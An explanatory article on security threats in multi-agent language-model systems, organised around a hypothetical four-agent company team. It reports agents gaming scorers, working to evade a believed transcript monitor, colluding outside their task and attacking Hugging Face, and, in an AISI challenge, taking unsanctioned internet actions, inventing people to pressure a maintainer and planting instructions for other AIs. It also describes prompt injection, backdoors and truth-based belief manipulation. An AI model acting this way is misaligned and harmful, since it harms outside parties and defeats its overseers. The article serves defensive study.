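# How malicious agents and corrupted artifacts make other agents misbehave in multi-agent systems

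## Agents, artifacts and the environment they share

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several agents share an environment and affect one another's work. An agent is a program that perceives its environment, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out. Engineers designed such systems for factories and simulations long before anyone built them around large language models, which generate text by continuing the text they receive. In the newer systems, one agent may search the web while another writes code and a third emails the results.

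An agent in a multi-agent system can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause harm if another agent deceives it or someone alters a tool, file or record it relies on. How that happens depends on what reaches the agent from outside and by which route, so it helps to start with the system's parts and how they connect.

### The agents-and-artifacts model

A designer could model everything in a system as an agent, down to the door sensor. Some factory engineers did roughly that. Amaral, Cranefield and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Industrial Artifacts and Agents Through Apache Camel*, object that this makes the system more complex and makes it harder to keep information about the surroundings in step. They would reserve agents for the parts that must act on their own initiative and treat the rest as simpler, passive components. (They argue this more than they measure it. Their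 load tests compared two ways of connecting passive components, with a single agent in charge of both.)

The passive components are called artifacts. Ricci, Viroli and Omicini (2007), in *Give agents their artifacts*, proposed the agents-and-artifacts approach for engineering the environments in which agents work. Omicini, Ricci and Viroli (2008), in *Artifacts in the A&A meta-model for multi-agent systems*, set out the definitions at length. They define an agent by its autonomy, meaning that it holds its own thread of control and the criterion that governs it. Other components cannot invoke an agent the way a program invokes a function. They can only make a request, which the agent may refuse. An artifact is a computational thing meant for agents to use. It has no goals of its own and responds when an agent operates it. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous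 Agents on the Web*, describe a multi-agent system as a changing set of agents in a shared environment that itself consists of a changing set of artifacts.

Only data crosses an agent's boundary, never control, so Omicini and colleagues conclude that the only direct way to affect another agent's state is to give it information. They were writing about communication, but the point also applies to an attacker who has no access to an agent's code. Such an attacker can still try to choose what the agent reads.

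Artifacts mainly offer agents operations, which are actions an agent can perform on them, and observable properties, which are values an agent can read. *Agents & Artifacts at the Knowledge Level* (Burattini, Ciortea and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a room with a lamp and a presence detector. The detector has an observable property, whether anyone is there, and the lamp has two operations, on and off. An agent with the goal of saving energy monitors the detector and controls the lamp. If the detector reports that the room is empty while people are sitting in it, the agent turns off their light even though the agent itself is working correctly.

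An agent that reasons about its tools depends on their descriptions as well as their readings. Omicini and colleagues describe artifacts that come with a function description, operating instructions and a list of operations. The agent uses the description to select an artifact, the instructions to plan its use, and the list to call its operations. These steps are only as reliable as the text is accurate. Omicini and colleagues treat predictable behaviour as a desirable feature of artifacts rather than a defining one, which seems right because a detector that gives false readings is still an artifact, and agents will still use it.

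They also distinguish four kinds of interaction: agents communicate with agents, agents operate artifacts, artifacts present themselves to agents, and artifacts link to other artifacts. The last kind is easy to overlook. For example, a spreadsheet that draws its figures from a database will pass on a false figure before any agent uses either one.

### How a language-model agent runs

Language-model agents divide along much the same line. The agent is a model plus the ordinary software around it, and the artifacts are the tools, files and stores of text that it can reach. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the working cycle of Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. In outline:

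1. The software assembles a text, the prompt. It contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some notes on the machine and the user's request.
2. The model continues the text. It produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example a request to display a certain file.
3. The software carries out the call. The model only produces text; the software around it is what opens files and runs commands.
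4. The software appends the output to the prompt and sends the lengthened prompt back to the model.

The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. If the user replies, the next prompt also includes the earlier messages and tool calls.

The model keeps no separate record of the task between calls, so Codex resends the history each time. Each new prompt begins with the exact text of the old one, so a file that the agent read at the second step is normally still there at the fiftieth. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and when the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute that is supposed to preserve what matters.

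The model proposes actions and the software executes them, so the software can refuse an action, confine a command to certain folders, or ask the user first. The scope of these limits depends on the product. Bolin notes that Codex confines only the command-line tool that comes with it, and that tools users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

*MCPShield* (2026) puts the cycle into symbols, which makes it easier to see who supplies what. A tool's metadata is $d = \langle \text{name, description, schema} \rangle$, where the schema fixes the form that the arguments must take. At step $t$ the agent selects a tool by its metadata and supplies arguments $x_t$. It gets back an output $y_t$ and some feedback on the execution, $\tau_t$. Together these make a record

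$$C_t = \langle d, x_t, y_t, \tau_t \rangle,$$

and the agent's state changes according to

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, o_t, C_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the agent's observation at that step. Of the four items in $C_t$, the agent wrote only $x_t$. The other three come from the tool's side. When the developer of the agent also wrote and operates the tools, *MCPShield* observes, people typically assume that those three are trustworthy. The assumption is much harder to defend when the tool belongs to a stranger, and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, exists partly to make such connections easy.

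### Instructions and data in one text

The model receives standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a downloaded file as parts of one sequence. In Bolin's account, each message in the initial prompt is labeled with a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. The role indicates how much weight the content should have, but the weight it gets depends on how the model responds to the label. Nothing in the basic cycle checks whether a tool request arose from the user's sentence or from a sentence in a file.

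A conventional program that counts the words in a document does so regardless of what they mean, but a language model processes documents with the same mechanism it uses to process commands. It may therefore follow a sentence in a document that is phrased as a command.

Much useful work depends on agents following instructions that arrive through a tool, so developers can't simply train the model to disregard them all. A coding agent needs to follow the installation notes that come with a piece of software and act on the error message when a command fails. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) gives an example of how this can be exploited. A user asks a team of agents to show the contents of a file. The text in the file imitates an error message, and the agent that was only supposed to read the file runs it as a program. The paper attributes the attack's success to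 the same responsiveness to error reports that makes these systems good at ordinary tasks.

In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a language-model agent reads while working, and the agent follows them. It is indirect because the attacker does not need to address the agent, only to write something it will later read. A web page with a false price can also mislead an agent, but that is misinformation rather than prompt injection, and perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop it.

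### Where the comparison is loose

Tools resemble artifacts, but Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, call equating the two a significant oversimplification, for two main reasons. First, artifacts in the older systems had formal interfaces, and agents used them by following plans that named known operations. A language model instead reads a prose description of a tool and composes the call on the spot, which is more flexible but harder to verify. Second, the older artifacts persisted and had a state that several agents could watch and change, whereas many tools are closer to a capability that an agent uses and then leaves.

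The second reason applies to a calculator or a search function. It applies less to files, databases and shared notes, which are artifacts on any interpretation and which persist and change much as the 2008 definitions suggest.

A tool that itself contains a model is harder to classify. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) describes OpenDeepResearch, a system whose coding agent can ask a file viewer built on a language model about files, videos and images. The viewer has no task of its own, so by the test of autonomy it is an artifact. But it is less predictable than one hopes an artifact will be, and text inside a file could influence its answers as it could an agent's.

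A component's name does not reliably show whether it is an agent or a tool. In *AutoAgent* (2025), the orchestrator's only tools are three hand-offs to other agents, so agents appear as tools. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which describes a general-purpose system from Microsoft Research, does the reverse by calling a component an agent even though it runs code and shell commands deterministically and contains no model. It is safer to classify each component by whether it selects its own next action and, separately, by whether a model inside it processes text from outside.

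### Orchestrators and shared memory

Magentic-One also shows one way to divide the work in such a system. Its orchestrator is the agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to four other agents and combines their results. One of the four operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code, and the last is the deterministic component that runs the code. If a user asks for slides on recent research papers, the orchestrator might have the browser agent find and download the papers, the file agent extract the relevant passages, and the coding agent write a program that produces the slides.

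The orchestrator keeps two running documents, which Fourney and colleagues call ledgers. The task ledger contains given facts, facts to look up or derive, educated guesses and a plan in plain language. The progress ledger contains the orchestrator's answers to five questions at every step, including whether the task is complete, which agent should act next and what instruction it should get. If the team keeps stalling, the orchestrator revises the task ledger and the plan, and every agent then clears its context and starts again, but the contents of the revised ledger remain.

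A store of this kind is a shared memory if several agents can read or write it. Sources disagree on whether Magentic-One's ledger is one. *SentinelAgent* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in such systems, describes it as a collective memory open to all the agents, while Fourney and colleagues say that the orchestrator creates and updates it. The difference matters for security because, if only the orchestrator can write to the ledger, a false entry has to get past the orchestrator.

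Using an idea from cognitive science, Omicini and colleagues would count such a store as part of how the system thinks. They compare it to an address book, which extends a person's memory for telephone numbers. The book also changes how the person stores and retrieves the numbers, but the person comes to depend on it.

### A team of four and a notebook

The rest of the discussion uses the example of a hypothetical small company with a team of four language-model agents: an orchestrator, a web reader, a coder and a mailer. They share a notebook, a text store that lasts from one task to the next. Any of the four can add or change entries, and the entries do not record who wrote them.

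| Agent | Can read | Can write | Can execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request, reports from the other agents, the notebook | Assignments to the other agents, the notebook, the final answer | Nothing outside the team |
| Web reader | Its assignments, public web pages, the notebook | Reports to the orchestrator, the notebook | Searches and page visits |
| Coder | Its assignments, the project folder, the notebook | Reports to the orchestrator, the project folder, the notebook | Programs on the company's computer |
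| Mailer | Its assignments, the company mailbox, the address book, the notebook | Reports to the orchestrator, the notebook | Sending email from the company's account |

On an ordinary day, an employee asks which of three couriers would have been cheapest for last month's parcels, and wants the answer sent to a colleague in accounts. The orchestrator writes a short plan in the notebook and gives the web reader its assignment. The web reader visits the three couriers' sites and enters their rates in the notebook. The coder takes the rates from the notebook and the list of parcels from the project folder, writes and runs a program to work out the three totals, and enters them in the notebook. The mailer looks up the colleague in the address book, sends a message with the totals and reports back to the orchestrator, which tells the employee that the job is done.

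The totals in the mailer's message depend on text from three web pages that the company does not control. The mailer never opened a web page, and its only link to those three was the notebook.

A hostile agent or an altered artifact could enter this task at several places:

- The couriers' web pages. Whoever can edit one of them chooses text that goes into the web reader's prompt.
- The tools. Each agent works from descriptions of its tools and takes in their output, and the company may not have written either.
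- The project folder. The coder reads the list of parcels there, and it can also run any program that it finds.
- The mailbox and the address book. Anyone in the world can put text into the mailbox by sending an email, and a single changed line in the address book redirects a message.
- The notebook. All four agents rely on it, and an entry from last week looks the same as one from five minutes ago.
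- The agents themselves. An attacker might have planted one of them or taken it over, and its reports and notebook entries would look like any others. A hostile orchestrator would be the worst case, since it writes everyone else's assignments.

The task can also go wrong at most of these places without an attacker. A courier's page may be out of date, or the coder may get a sum wrong.

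## When a failure counts as induced

Suppose the mailer in the team of four sends last month's parcel costs to a stranger. Someone may have changed a line in the address book, or the mailer may have confused two people with similar names, with no attacker involved. One way to find out is to restore the address book, run the task again and see whether the message still goes to the stranger.

Induced misbehaviour is behaviour that violates an agent's intended purpose or limits and would not have occurred without a malicious agent or a corrupted artifact. A malicious agent is one whose outputs or actions serve an aim hostile to the system, whether an attacker planted it, an attacker took it over, or it turned hostile by itself. A corrupted artifact is one that someone made or altered to mislead the agents that use it. Investigators can test whether a failure was induced by replacing the malicious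 agent with an honest one, or the corrupted artifact with a clean one, while keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the failure disappears.

The honest replacement needs to do the same job. If the company deletes a hostile web reader instead of replacing it, nobody collects the couriers' rates, so the mailer has nothing to send and the failure disappears only because the work has stopped.

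A language model's output also varies from run to run, so one run with each version of the component proves little. Let $p_1$ be the share of runs that fail with the hostile component in place and $p_0$ the share that fail with the honest replacement. If the mailer misdirects 40 of 100 messages with the altered address book and 2 of 100 with the correct one, then $p_1 - p_0 = 0.38$. Assuming that the alteration never prevents a mistake, about 38 of the 40 failures are induced, but these rates don't identify which ones.

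Two corruptions can mask each other. If an attacker has put the same wrong address in both the address book and the notebook, restoring only one may change nothing, so neither will appear to have caused the failure. It is better to restore every suspected item first, then put the altered versions back one at a time.

### Failures that look similar

An agent's own defect remains when malicious teammates and corrupted artifacts are replaced with honest and clean ones. For example, if a coder agent adds a column of parcel weights twice because of its own defect, it will also do so with honest teammates and an untouched project folder.

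Accidental faults are harder to classify. If a courier forgets to update its price page and the web reader copies the old rate, correcting the page fixes the failure, just as it would if a rival had falsified the price. The swap traces the failure to the page but can't show whether anyone meant to mislead. That takes other evidence, such as the page's edit history. The distinction matters for defence because an attacker, unlike an accident, chooses the most damaging error and tries another if the first one fails.

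Honest agents can also interfere with each other's work. The coder might tidy the notebook and delete an entry that the mailer still needed. No agent here is hostile, so there is none to replace with an honest one, and another honest coder with the same instructions might delete the same entry.

Induced failures are hardest to separate from failures caused by a misaligned goal, meaning an aim of the agent's own that departs from what its designers wanted. For example, an agent might pursue a high score from an automated grader at the expense of the task the grader is supposed to measure. Such an agent misbehaves without being deceived once it has an opportunity, and a message from another agent may provide one. A misaligned agent can also be the malicious agent that causes another agent's failure.

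### What "well-designed" can mean

Most induced failures require both an attack and something in the victim that lets the attack work. If the mailer could only write to addresses inside the company, an altered address book could not make it send the costs to an outsider. It is therefore unclear in what sense the mailer was working as designed.

One view is that the failure was not induced, because openness to manipulation is a design flaw. The company's notebook does not record who wrote each entry, even though the engineers knew, or should have known, that their agents would read text written by strangers, including hostile web pages. On this view, calling the failure "induced" understates the engineers' responsibility.

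The other answer is that an agent that must act on what others tell it will have this weakness. The web reader can learn courier prices only from what people publish. If it checked a second site, it would still be relying on what others publish. An agent that used only information it could verify for itself would be very hard to deceive, but it couldn't answer an employee's question about couriers.

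Much of this disagreement is over the factual question of whether another design would resist the manipulation and still be practical for the job. Adding author labels to the notebook would surely meet this test, so leaving them out is a flaw. Probably no practical design would resist a false price on a courier's own page. "Works as designed" can therefore only mean that the agent does its task within its limits when its partners are honest and its artifacts are intact. An induced failure can still be one that the designers should have prevented.

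### From safe agents to a safe system

Developers often test agents one at a time, and it is tempting to conclude that if each agent passed its safety tests, the system is safe. Write $T_i$ for the set of inputs on which developers tested agent $i$, and $R_i$ for the set of inputs that can reach it in the running system. The argument needs at least four premises:

1. Each agent $i$ behaves safely on the inputs in $T_i$.
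2. $T_i$ covers $R_i$, or comes close enough that the results carry over.
3. If every agent behaves safely on its own inputs, the outcome of the whole is safe.
4. The agents and artifacts in the running system are the ones that the developers tested.

Even if the agents passed their tests, which only sample a language model's behaviour, the first problem is coverage, because $R_i$ depends on the other agents. A developer who tests the mailer gives it sensible assignments. In the team, the mailer gets its assignments from an orchestrator, which has read a notebook that the web reader filled from strangers' pages. Once the web reader passes on something false, the mailer receives inputs that the developer may never have considered, and an attacker looks for such inputs.

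A multi-agent system can be unsafe even when tests cover every agent completely and every agent passes. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), surveys 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. It cites experiments in which harmless fragments of a prompt become harmful in combination, and others in which combining the data each agent is allowed to see reveals a secret. In such cases every agent can pass its own test without cheating, so more tests of the same kind would not find the problem.

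Whether we can assume that the running system is the one that was tested depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none can act on the whole system. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

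The four-agent team falls under singular governance, since one company controls every agent. That changes if its web reader starts negotiating rates with the couriers' own agents. However thoroughly the company tests its reader, a courier can still change the model behind its agent overnight. The company also can't fully apply the counterfactual test, because it can't replace a courier's agent with an honest one to see what happens. The report by Reid and colleagues offers a framework with selected examples rather than measurements, so it can't settle how common such failures are. But the argument that safe agents guarantee a safe system fails if any of its premises can be false.

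It can also overestimate the risk. A second agent that checks the first may make the pair safer than either agent alone, and Yang and colleagues point out that the same architecture can raise or lower the risk depending on the models, roles and property in question.

### Four roles of interaction

An attack that succeeds against a team of agents might have succeeded just as well against a single agent. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish four roles that interaction can play in an effect. An inherited effect stays largely the same without the relation between the agents. An amplified effect can occur without that relation, but interaction changes how likely, far-reaching, lasting or damaging it is. A composition-induced effect appears only when agents or steps combine. A structurally multi-agent effect concerns a property that exists only between agents, such as the absence of collusion.

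| Role | Example in the team of four | Comparison that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | A courier's page leads the web reader to report a false rate | The web reader, working alone, makes the same mistake as often |
| Amplified | The false rate stays in the notebook and the coder uses it for weeks | Without the shared notebook, the error ends with the task |
| Composition-induced | The coder notes what each parcel contained and the mailer notes who received it; together the entries reveal who bought what | Neither agent's entries reveal it separately |
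| Structurally multi-agent | Two planted agents secretly agree on which courier to recommend | No single-agent version exists, so the comparison keeps both agents and blocks the secret agreement |

This comparison keeps the attack and disconnects the agents, whereas the test for induced misbehaviour keeps the team connected and swaps the hostile component for an honest one. If a false price would fool the web reader with or without a team around it, the failure is both induced, because an honest page would prevent it, and inherited, because the team contributed nothing to it.

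Many published experiments don't compare the multi-agent system with a single agent. Of the 197 works covered by Yang and colleagues, 44 mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 studied inherited or amplified effects, where the same attack can be run on a single agent. Only 6 did so. The other 15 ran the attack only on a multi-agent system or compared one multi-agent arrangement with another. They show that the attack works under those conditions, but a single agent might have failed just as often.

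Where a single-agent version makes no sense, researchers can still vary the relation they are studying, for example by cutting a line of communication. Of 36 such works, 12 made a comparison of that kind. (The two groups overlap, which is why they add up to more than 44.)

Better logs alone would not fill this gap. Twenty of the 44 works recorded full traces of each run. A trace can show that one agent received a false message and that another later called a tool. To show that the call depended on the message, someone has to replay the run with the message changed, which is a smaller version of the swap.

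### True reports and a false conclusion

The definition is harder to apply when everything the agents read is true than when an attacker plants a falsehood. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in a simulated social-media environment, using tweets about six news events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. They used tweets labeled true or not a rumour as raw material to try to make agents believe rumours labeled false or unverified.

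A team of attacking agents selected the true material, reworded it and put it in an order that would suggest the rumour, then posted it through several accounts. The victims were language-model analysts that read the feed and reported what had happened. Formally, a fragment $e$ satisfies the local truth constraint if it fits the real state of the world $G^*$:

$$P(e \mid G^*) = 1.$$

A set of fragments $\mathcal{E}$ satisfies the global lie condition if it makes the fabricated hypothesis $H_f$ more probable to the reader than the real one $H_r$:

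$$P(H_f \mid \mathcal{E}) > P(H_r \mid \mathcal{E}).$$

The attackers look for a sequence of fragments that satisfies both. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives an example. The rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first person to die in the Charlie Hebdo attack. The posts placed him near the start of the attack and later reported his death. Neither fact shows who died first, yet all five analysts accepted the rumour.

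Across fourteen models, the analysts accepted the target claims in 74.4% of runs with proprietary models and 70.6% with open-weight (downloadable) ones. In the follow-up, which used 1,090 target claims, the open-weight rate was 70.3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The models tested are older or smaller by late-2026 standards, so the averages may not hold for the strongest ones. Some target claims were unverified rather than false, so acceptance shows that an analyst believed something unsupported, though not necessarily untrue.

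The attackers assembled the feed to mislead, so the feed as a whole is a corrupted artifact even though no single post is false. Restoring it means replacing their selection with what honest accounts would have posted about the same event. The headline percentages are values of $p_1$, so judging whether the failure is induced also requires $p_0$, measured with the honest feed.

An experiment that weakened the attackers can partly substitute for a comparison with honest accounts. When a single model with one prompt replaced the whole attacking team, acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours fell from 77.0% to 26.8%. The weaker attacker was still trying to plant the rumour, so honest accounts would presumably have led to acceptance no more often. If so, about 50 of the 77 percentage points come from how the attackers arranged the facts, and most of the acceptances count as induced.

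The follow-up complicates this a little, because it suggests that the storytelling may matter more than the choice of facts. In artificial worlds with known facts, the researchers compared full attacks with narratives that the same writing procedure produced from randomly chosen relevant fragments. A model's response varied from post to post by about the same amount in both cases. However, this variation is not an acceptance rate, and the random fragments were not an honest feed, since they still went into a narrative about an unsupported claim.

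What the group adds is less clear than one might expect. *Lying with Truths* argues that analysts who endorse the rumour lend it credibility with whoever reads their reports. In the follow-up, majority votes among five analysts accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the targets, depending on the group of models. A judge model that saw the feed and all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. A lone analyst was already accepting about 70% or more on average, so the collective error looks largely inherited from its members. The group failed to correct the error, but these figures don't show that it made it worse. (All five analysts had read the same feed, so their agreement was not independent evidence.)

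The follow-up also bears on whether gullibility is an avoidable flaw or comes with the ability to combine reports. Hu and colleagues added a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim, and gave its assessment to the analysts. Across four models, decisions on the same feeds became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate, so some of the gullibility was avoidable. But the monitor does not combine posts. When the researchers built feeds in the same way around claims that were not rumours, it found an establishing post in only 38.8% of them. An analyst that strictly required the monitor's approval would reject many sound conclusions that depend on reading two reports together.

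### The Hugging Face incident

The other hard case had no outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity evaluations with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

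These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 of the board's messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken in the specified way. Agents with an impossible task often started looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer before they had contact with each other. During that search, they came across traces of other agents in a shared internal service. One agent posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

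The agents then divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and those who took them often passed parts on to others. Recruiters pressed agents that were nearly out of budget to risk their own tasks in experiments for the group's benefit. The attack grew out of this work, mainly because the agents expected to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and over 90% of them joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task, but said they were joining because the results would be useful to the board and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

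The agents had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI was running no such check. METR believes that efforts to defeat the supposed check account for most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began. The false belief spread from agent to agent, but nobody had planted it, so it was an accidental fault under the definition.

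The organisers count as malicious agents, since the definition includes an agent that turns hostile by itself. For agents that joined late, the most plausible reading is that other agents induced them to attack Hugging Face but not to cheat. If the board had carried only honest messages, a late joiner probably would not have attacked Hugging Face, because the target, the means and often the assignment came from other agents. METR also judges that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But the late joiner would probably still have tried to cheat, because agents typically found the board while they were already trying to do so.

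The 90% is a rate among agents that had mostly gone looking for a way around the rules, so an agent with a solvable task and no such history might have responded quite differently. Inducement also can't explain every failure, because the agent that opened the main board didn't know of an earlier board and had received no instruction from a peer.

OpenAI's accounts emphasize the agents' role more than the company's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models under reduced safeguards whose actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story about the company's technical report, the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company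 missed or did not act on several signs of this behaviour. In the technical report, OpenAI also claims that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not test the effect of safeguards, but thinks the classifiers OpenAI had switched off for the evaluation would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about numbers. METR relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, and found that these readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR's remit did not cover how training had shaped the behaviour. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions, but METR did not investigate this.

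A direct test would give the same models the same tasks, first with the board closed and then with an honest board, and count how many still looked for a way into someone else's systems. METR could not run this test because about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers after the incident.

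## Malicious agents and the threat models that describe them

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no attacker behind them, but in most research on malicious agents, a person or organisation has gained control of an agent in order to cause harm. How the attacker gained control matters for defence because it determines which checks the agent has already passed.

### Four origins

An outsider can plant an agent. If the company lets any price-checking agent on the internet post rates to its notebook, the attacker only has to register one. Planting one in a closed team is harder because the attacker has to break in or persuade an insider to help.

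A company can also bring in an agent supplied by an untrusted party. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. A system may include agents that third parties built, or several organisations may each run some of the agents. If one of those organisations is dishonest, all of its agents may be malicious.

Testing a supplied agent before using it may not help much. A model can have a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue triggers it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews an early demonstration called BadAgent, in which researchers fine-tuned three small models on partly poisoned data. With the trigger present, the attacks succeeded in more than 85% of trials. Without it, the models never carried out the covert action, so a buyer who didn't know the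 trigger would have seen an agent that worked. Further training on clean data generally left the success rate above 90%. The trigger could also be part of a web page, so the attacker needed no further contact with the agent. (The models are old, and in the main experiments half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, which is more than most attackers could manage.)

An attacker can also take over an honest agent after deployment, for example through a weakness in the computer that runs it. Checks made when agents join the system can't catch this, because the agent was still honest when it passed them. After the takeover, it keeps its name, its permissions and the other agents' trust.

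Finally, an agent can turn hostile without any attacker. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused. The agents also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them, and one left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

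Most of the 19 actions belong to one sustained effort by one agent, so they are far from independent. AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed. It is still unclear how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. Anthropic also plans to assess the transcripts.

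### Why infected agents are a separate category

Suppose a courier's page contains an instruction to recommend that courier in every report, and the web reader follows it. The coder then reads the web reader's report and repeats the recommendation in its own. The coder is now an infected agent, meaning an originally benign agent that passes on harmful influence without being directly controlled by an attacker.

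Infected agents are worth distinguishing from malicious ones partly because they need a different remedy. If the company removes the instruction from the coder's context and from the notebook, the coder should work as before, whereas an agent with a backdoor would stay dangerous after the same cleaning. The distinction also matters because many defences assume a maximum number of malicious agents. If a defence assumes at most two in a group of ten, an attacker who controls one agent is within that limit, but if three others are infected, four agents could give bad answers.

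The distinction between an agent that has been taken over and one that has been infected is less clear when an attacker can keep sending instructions. In *MAStrike*, a study of coordinated attacks, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count an agent as compromised if the attacker manipulates its prompt, its tools or its surroundings. An agent that reliably follows the attacker's latest text seems better described as taken over, while one that only repeats a single bad instruction is infected.

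### From mobile agents to Byzantine agents

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, position, powers and knowledge, and the property to be protected. Researchers were writing threat models for agents well before language models could run agents.

In the 1990s the concern was mobile agents, programs that moved from one computer to another during a task and carried their data with them. A shopping agent might visit three couriers' computers in turn, collect a price from each, and return with the lowest. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999; US National Institute of Standards and Technology Special Publication 800-19) sorts the threats by who attacks whom. An agent can attack its host (the computer that runs it), a host can attack an agent, one agent can attack another, and outsiders can attack the agent system.

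Attacks by the host are especially hard to prevent. The second courier's computer must read the agent's code to run it, so it can probably read the first courier's price and delete it or undercut it by a cent. Language-model agents seldom move between computers, but whoever runs an agent's model and software can likewise read and change its entire prompt. Many companies rent both from someone else.

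*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, describes generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger. Some are traitors, and a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. A Byzantine agent is one that may behave arbitrarily, including lying and coordinating with others. Motive doesn't matter in this model, so a broken sensor and a spy both count as Byzantine. A guarantee proved against Byzantine agents covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it holds only while the number of Byzantine agents stays below some limit.

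Recent work on language models uses the word "Byzantine" more loosely. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an agent that gives inconsistent or nonsensical output, and notes that such an agent is easier to detect than a persuasive one. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies it both to honest agents that run on a weak model, which it calls "faulty Byzantine", and to an adversarial agent that gives poor answers and claims complete confidence in them. Both usages are acceptable, but a system that withstands nonsense may still fail against the traitor in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), who might be consistent, well informed and right about everything except one number.

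### Positions and powers

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions from which someone can attack a multi-agent system. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, such as a courier's web page. A user-level adversary acts through the ordinary user interface, as a dishonest employee could. A member adversary controls one or more of the agents. An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the notebook's storage, the software that routes messages, or the monitoring.

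A malicious web reader, coder or mailer is a member adversary. A malicious orchestrator is both a member and part of the infrastructure. An attacker can change position during an attack, for instance by sending an email from outside and then taking control of the mailer.

Yang and colleagues point out that a defender cannot tell from an attacker's position alone what the attacker can do. Two attackers may both control the web reader, but one who can also rewrite the coder's messages poses a very different threat. Listing an attacker's powers separately is more informative.

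| Power | Example in the team of four | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The web reader reports a false rate | A second source for the same rate |
| Sending different messages to different recipients | The web reader gives the orchestrator one rate and the coder another | Recipients compare what they received |
| Forging identities | The web reader writes a notebook entry in the orchestrator's name | Entries carry a signature that only the named author can produce |
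| Colluding | The web reader reports a false rate and the coder vouches for it | Checks by agents that the attacker is unlikely to control |
| Altering messages in transit | Someone changes the recipient in an assignment on its way to the mailer | Signed messages, which show any change |
| Seeing others' answers | A planted second web reader waits for the first one's rate, then reports one just different enough to matter | Agents submit their answers before any of them can see the rest |

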